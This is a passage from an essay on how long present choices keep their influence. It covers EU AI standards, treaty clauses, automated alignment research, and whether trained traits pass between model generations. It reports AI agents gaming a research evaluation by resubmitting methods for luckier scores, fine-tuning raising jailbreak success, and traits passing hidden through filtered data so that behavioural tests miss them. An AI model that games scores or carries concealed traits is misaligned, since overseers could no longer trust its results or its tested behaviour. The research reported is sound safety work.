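Uncertainty about the later rate, however, raises the standard's chance of surviving. Suppose rates of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent a year are equally likely. The chance of surviving those thousand years is the average of the chances under each rate, or about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the world is stable. The standard's chance of surviving from start to finish is then about 7 per cent. Using the average rate of about 0.5 per cent would wrongly put the chance of surviving the thousand years at 0.6 per cent.

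Multiplying the chances can also be misleading, because meeting one condition can make another less likely to hold. An obviously good idea is more likely to survive, but also more likely to occur to someone else. Suppose half of all candidates are obvious ideas, each with a 25 per cent chance of surviving and a 10 per cent chance that nobody else would have had it. The other half are odd ideas, for which these chances are 5 and 50 per cent. The averages are 15 and 30 per cent, as in the example, and multiplying them gives 4.5 per cent. But the true chance of meeting both conditions is 2.5 per cent for each kind of idea.

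The expected benefit is lower still if it is unclear whether a lasting effect would be good or bad. If the effect has a 60 per cent chance of being good and a 40 per cent chance of being equally bad, its expected value is one-fifth that of an effect certain to be good. A 4 per cent chance of producing it is then worth about as much as a 0.8 per cent chance of producing the certainly good effect.

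The 20 per cent chance of surviving the transition is the number with the least evidence behind it. The portage towns and the railway gauge survived the industrial revolution, but researchers noticed them because they survived. If the true chance is 2 per cent, every result in the table is ten times smaller.

### A European AI standard

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets general requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Companies that follow the official European standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing some of the rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

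Much of what the European AI standards require would probably have become common practice without them. ISO, which set the sizes of shipping containers, published a standard for managing AI in 2023, and the American standards agency published a framework for AI risks the same year. The exact European wording is less likely to have arisen elsewhere, but the details may matter less than having a common standard, as with the dimensions of the container.

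A European standard could reinforce itself. Auditors would learn it, software companies would build tools for it, and foreign firms that sell in Europe might use it everywhere to avoid running two systems. This could protect it for decades under ordinary conditions.

The act's weakness is that it assumes a company puts a product on the market and people can oversee it. If AI systems come to design and modify one another continuously, many of its requirements may no longer apply. The parts most likely to keep their influence are those that later systems would still need, such as a common format for recording what an AI system has done or a rule about who may shut it down.

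Governments can also undo AI rules quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest AI training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is harder to repeal, but it provides for regular reviews, and a future EU that depended on advanced AI might have strong reasons to change it.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests putting small clauses into laws and treaties before anyone cares enough to fight over them. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", and that short phrase covers bodies in the solar system with far more resources than the Moon. A new agreement could say that nobody may claim resources beyond the solar system without international consent. Few people would object today, and negotiators might later treat the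 clause as the default. This resembles choosing a railway gauge before any railways exist, when there is no track to replace. But a treaty clause doesn't reinforce itself as a gauge does, and a country able to reach other stars could ignore it.

Forethought also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law and constitution naturally ends after 19 years. Intelsat began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. An expiry date makes a rule less likely to last but gives people a chance to correct mistakes, which is a sensible trade if Thorstad is right about how poorly we foresee long-term effects. A temporary rule may still have a lasting influence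 by determining who helps write the next one.

### Will AI redo today's safety research?

AI may soon be able to redo much of AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce ten measurable faults in small AI models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

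For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They closed almost all of the remaining gap to the best possible result for about $18,000.

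Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human researchers wasn't equal. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI result is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck may have improved it. This matters for judging who is the better researcher, but less for whether today's work will be easy to replace, because future AI agents will also be able to make many attempts.

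Human research still influenced what the agents did. When they tried to correct the habit of agreeing with mistaken users, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, building on a method that people had published in 2023. The agents closed 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in a run with a review of earlier research and 21 per cent in a run without it, though one run of each kind is weak evidence. But when a different kind of training worked better on two of the faults, the agents switched to it. They copied published work as long as it was useful, so an inferior method is unlikely to last just because people thought of it first.

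Work on what to measure may be harder to replace. People chose the tests in this study, and the agents could not make progress on a fault that had no test. If developers train many generations of AI against an early definition of deception, that definition could have a large influence. But AI systems will probably learn to write tests too, and Chen and colleagues propose building a tool for this.

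Research that people need before they can trust automated research may also keep its influence. A second AI system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Better ways to catch cheating would be useful while AI is taking over the research, even if AI would have discovered them a few years later. If the transition comes soon, a lead of only a few years may outlast it.

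The direction of such work is also hard to foresee. Thorstad points out that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. They lost their places on its board after a dispute in late 2023. He suggests that the money may have helped to fund a company that will build dangerous systems. It's too early to know, but a safety programme that also makes AI more capable could likewise contribute to dangerous systems.

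### Do trained traits pass to later models?

If AI systems train their successors, safety research might also keep its influence through the models themselves. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 correct faults in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. But neither this test nor the main study by Chen and colleagues examined whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks.

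Other experiments on later training give mixed results. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on average, 84 per cent of the gains from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), training on educational material about chemistry raised the success rate of attempts to get around the models' safety rules from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 new ones brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that rewarding good behaviour made a model more resistant to later harmful training. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of it for any purpose might have had the same effect.

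Those experiments trained the same model further. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a trait passes from one model to the next. They trained a small language model to prefer owls, then had it continue thousands of number sequences. After removing any output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. That copy then produced the numbers used to train the next one. They repeated this for ten generations, in three separate chains.

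The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions that asked it to choose an animal. The first generation after it did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, while the untrained model never did. The decline slowed over time. From the first to the fifth generation, about 86 per cent of the effect survived each generation, a half-life of between four and five generations. From the fifth to the tenth, about 93 per cent survived each generation, a half-life of nine or ten.

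A model could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that the models had received during training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. They then calculated the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original's activity. This made the original mention owls in about 19 per cent of answers, even without the standard instructions. A test of behaviour alone could therefore miss an inherited trait, much as the memory of the Ottoman sieges did not show in Austrian election results until a party revived it.

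Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at a low level. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. In another chain, the first model mostly answered in words, which left little training material, and the trait died out at once. A preference for owls is also much simpler than honesty or a willingness to accept human control.

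Every generation in the experiment began as a copy of the same model, but AI companies regularly replace the models they build on. In earlier experiments, hidden traits passed only between models that shared a starting point or behaved alike, though more recent work suggests that ordinary text can pass traits between models of different designs. A company that starts its next model from scratch may therefore lose a trait unless it deliberately trains the new model to have it.
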